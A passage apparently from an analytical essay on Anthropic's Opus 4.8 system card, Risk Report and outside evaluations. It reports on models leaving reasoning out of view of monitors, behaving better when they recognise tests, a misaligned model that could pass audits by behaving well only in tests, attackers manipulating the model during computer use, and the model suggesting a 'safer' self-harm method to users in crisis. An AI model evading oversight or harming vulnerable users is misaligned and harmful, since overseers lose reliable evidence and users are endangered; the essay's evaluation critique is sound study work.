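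Anthropic accepts that reading the model's reasoning may not be enough to monitor this behaviour. It also found that Opus 4.8 is bad at following instructions about what to include in its reasoning, which suggests that the model would struggle to hide something on purpose. The critic points out that a model can also leave reasoning unwritten without intending to hide it. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding, but it makes the finding less reassuring.

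Another problem is evaluation awareness, since models may behave differently when they recognize a test. When the UK's AI Security Institute asked Opus 4.8 to distinguish tests from real use, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic then suppressed the internal activity associated with this awareness, and the model's cooperation with misuse and unprompted deception increased moderately. Anthropic interprets this to mean that awareness may make the model modestly more honest and thorough. The experiment is hard to interpret, because suppressing one meaningless pattern of activity reduced the model's remarks about being tested about as much as suppressing the awareness-related activity did.

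If awareness does improve the model's behaviour, the audit overstates how well it behaves outside tests. In the extreme case, a badly aligned model that always behaved well in tests would pass the audit as easily as a well aligned one, as in the third row of Kaur's table. The experiment doesn't show that Opus 4.8 is such a model, but a good audit result can't rule it out.

The critic also objects that the evaluating models were closely related to the model they tested. Opus 4.7 summarised the training transcripts and scored how well its successor kept to Anthropic's written principles, and a variant of Opus 4.7 conducted some of the audits. Anthropic acknowledged that the scores might reflect Opus 4.7's biases and checked whether judges gave higher scores to work labelled as Claude's. That check can't detect a mistake that both models make. The institute and another outside group, Andon Labs,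 ran their own tests, though on fewer scenarios than Anthropic used.

In one of the card's cyberattack tests, safety filters reduced the success rate from 78.8% to 1.0%. The critic notes that Anthropic tested the filters against normal use, not against someone trying to get round them, so the 1.0% may not apply to a determined attacker. When attackers could make 200 attempts to manipulate Opus 4.8 while it operated a computer, they succeeded 57% of the time with safeguards on, compared with 14.3% for Opus 4.7. This is stronger evidence of a decline in resistance to manipulation than many published comparisons provide, because both models were tested with the same limit on attempts.

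Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closest to a reply, although it mainly concerns Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. It lists as limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes and that models may have stronger hidden abilities. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* adds that Anthropic considers its measures of awareness imperfect and has begun building test scenarios from real internal transcripts.

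The report draws on more than behavioural tests. Anthropic argues that severe, widespread misalignment is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed and gives four reasons: its experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, the way it trained these models, and the alignment assessment. It claims only that each reason makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

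Weak reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. If each of the four cut the odds to a third, together they would cut them to 1/81 of the original. They would lower the odds much less if they shared an assumption, such as that severe misalignment in earlier models would have shown up in tests. The critic's concerns about awareness and related judges are reasons to doubt that the four are fully independent.

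### Outside evaluators

Outside reviewers can check whether a developer's conclusions follow from its evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, their review questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low. The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could assess its reasoning but not repeat its measurements.

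Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. The reviewers say that it made no redactions and that its comments did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced greater access for independent evaluators.

In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make test results informative about settings other than those tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, expects this problem to grow as evaluators move from single models to groups of interacting agents, because each addition brings new sources of variation. NPR also found that evaluators depend on the companies they assess for access, which creates a lopsided relationship and potential conflicts of interest.

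Transluce tried to make its mental health test easier for others to check. It published the transcripts, more than a million judging results and a template of its legal agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Those companies also gave Transluce special access so it could compare their consumer apps with the APIs that evaluators usually test.

In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes suggested a supposedly safer method of self-harm to users in crisis, mainly when it ran without a system prompt. A stronger system prompt reduced such problems in Anthropic's own app. Transluce found that, apart from banners listing crisis resources, models were not generally safer in consumer apps than through the programming interface. This general pattern doesn't contradict Anthropic's result for one model, but it means that developers have to test their apps rather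 than assume they are safer.
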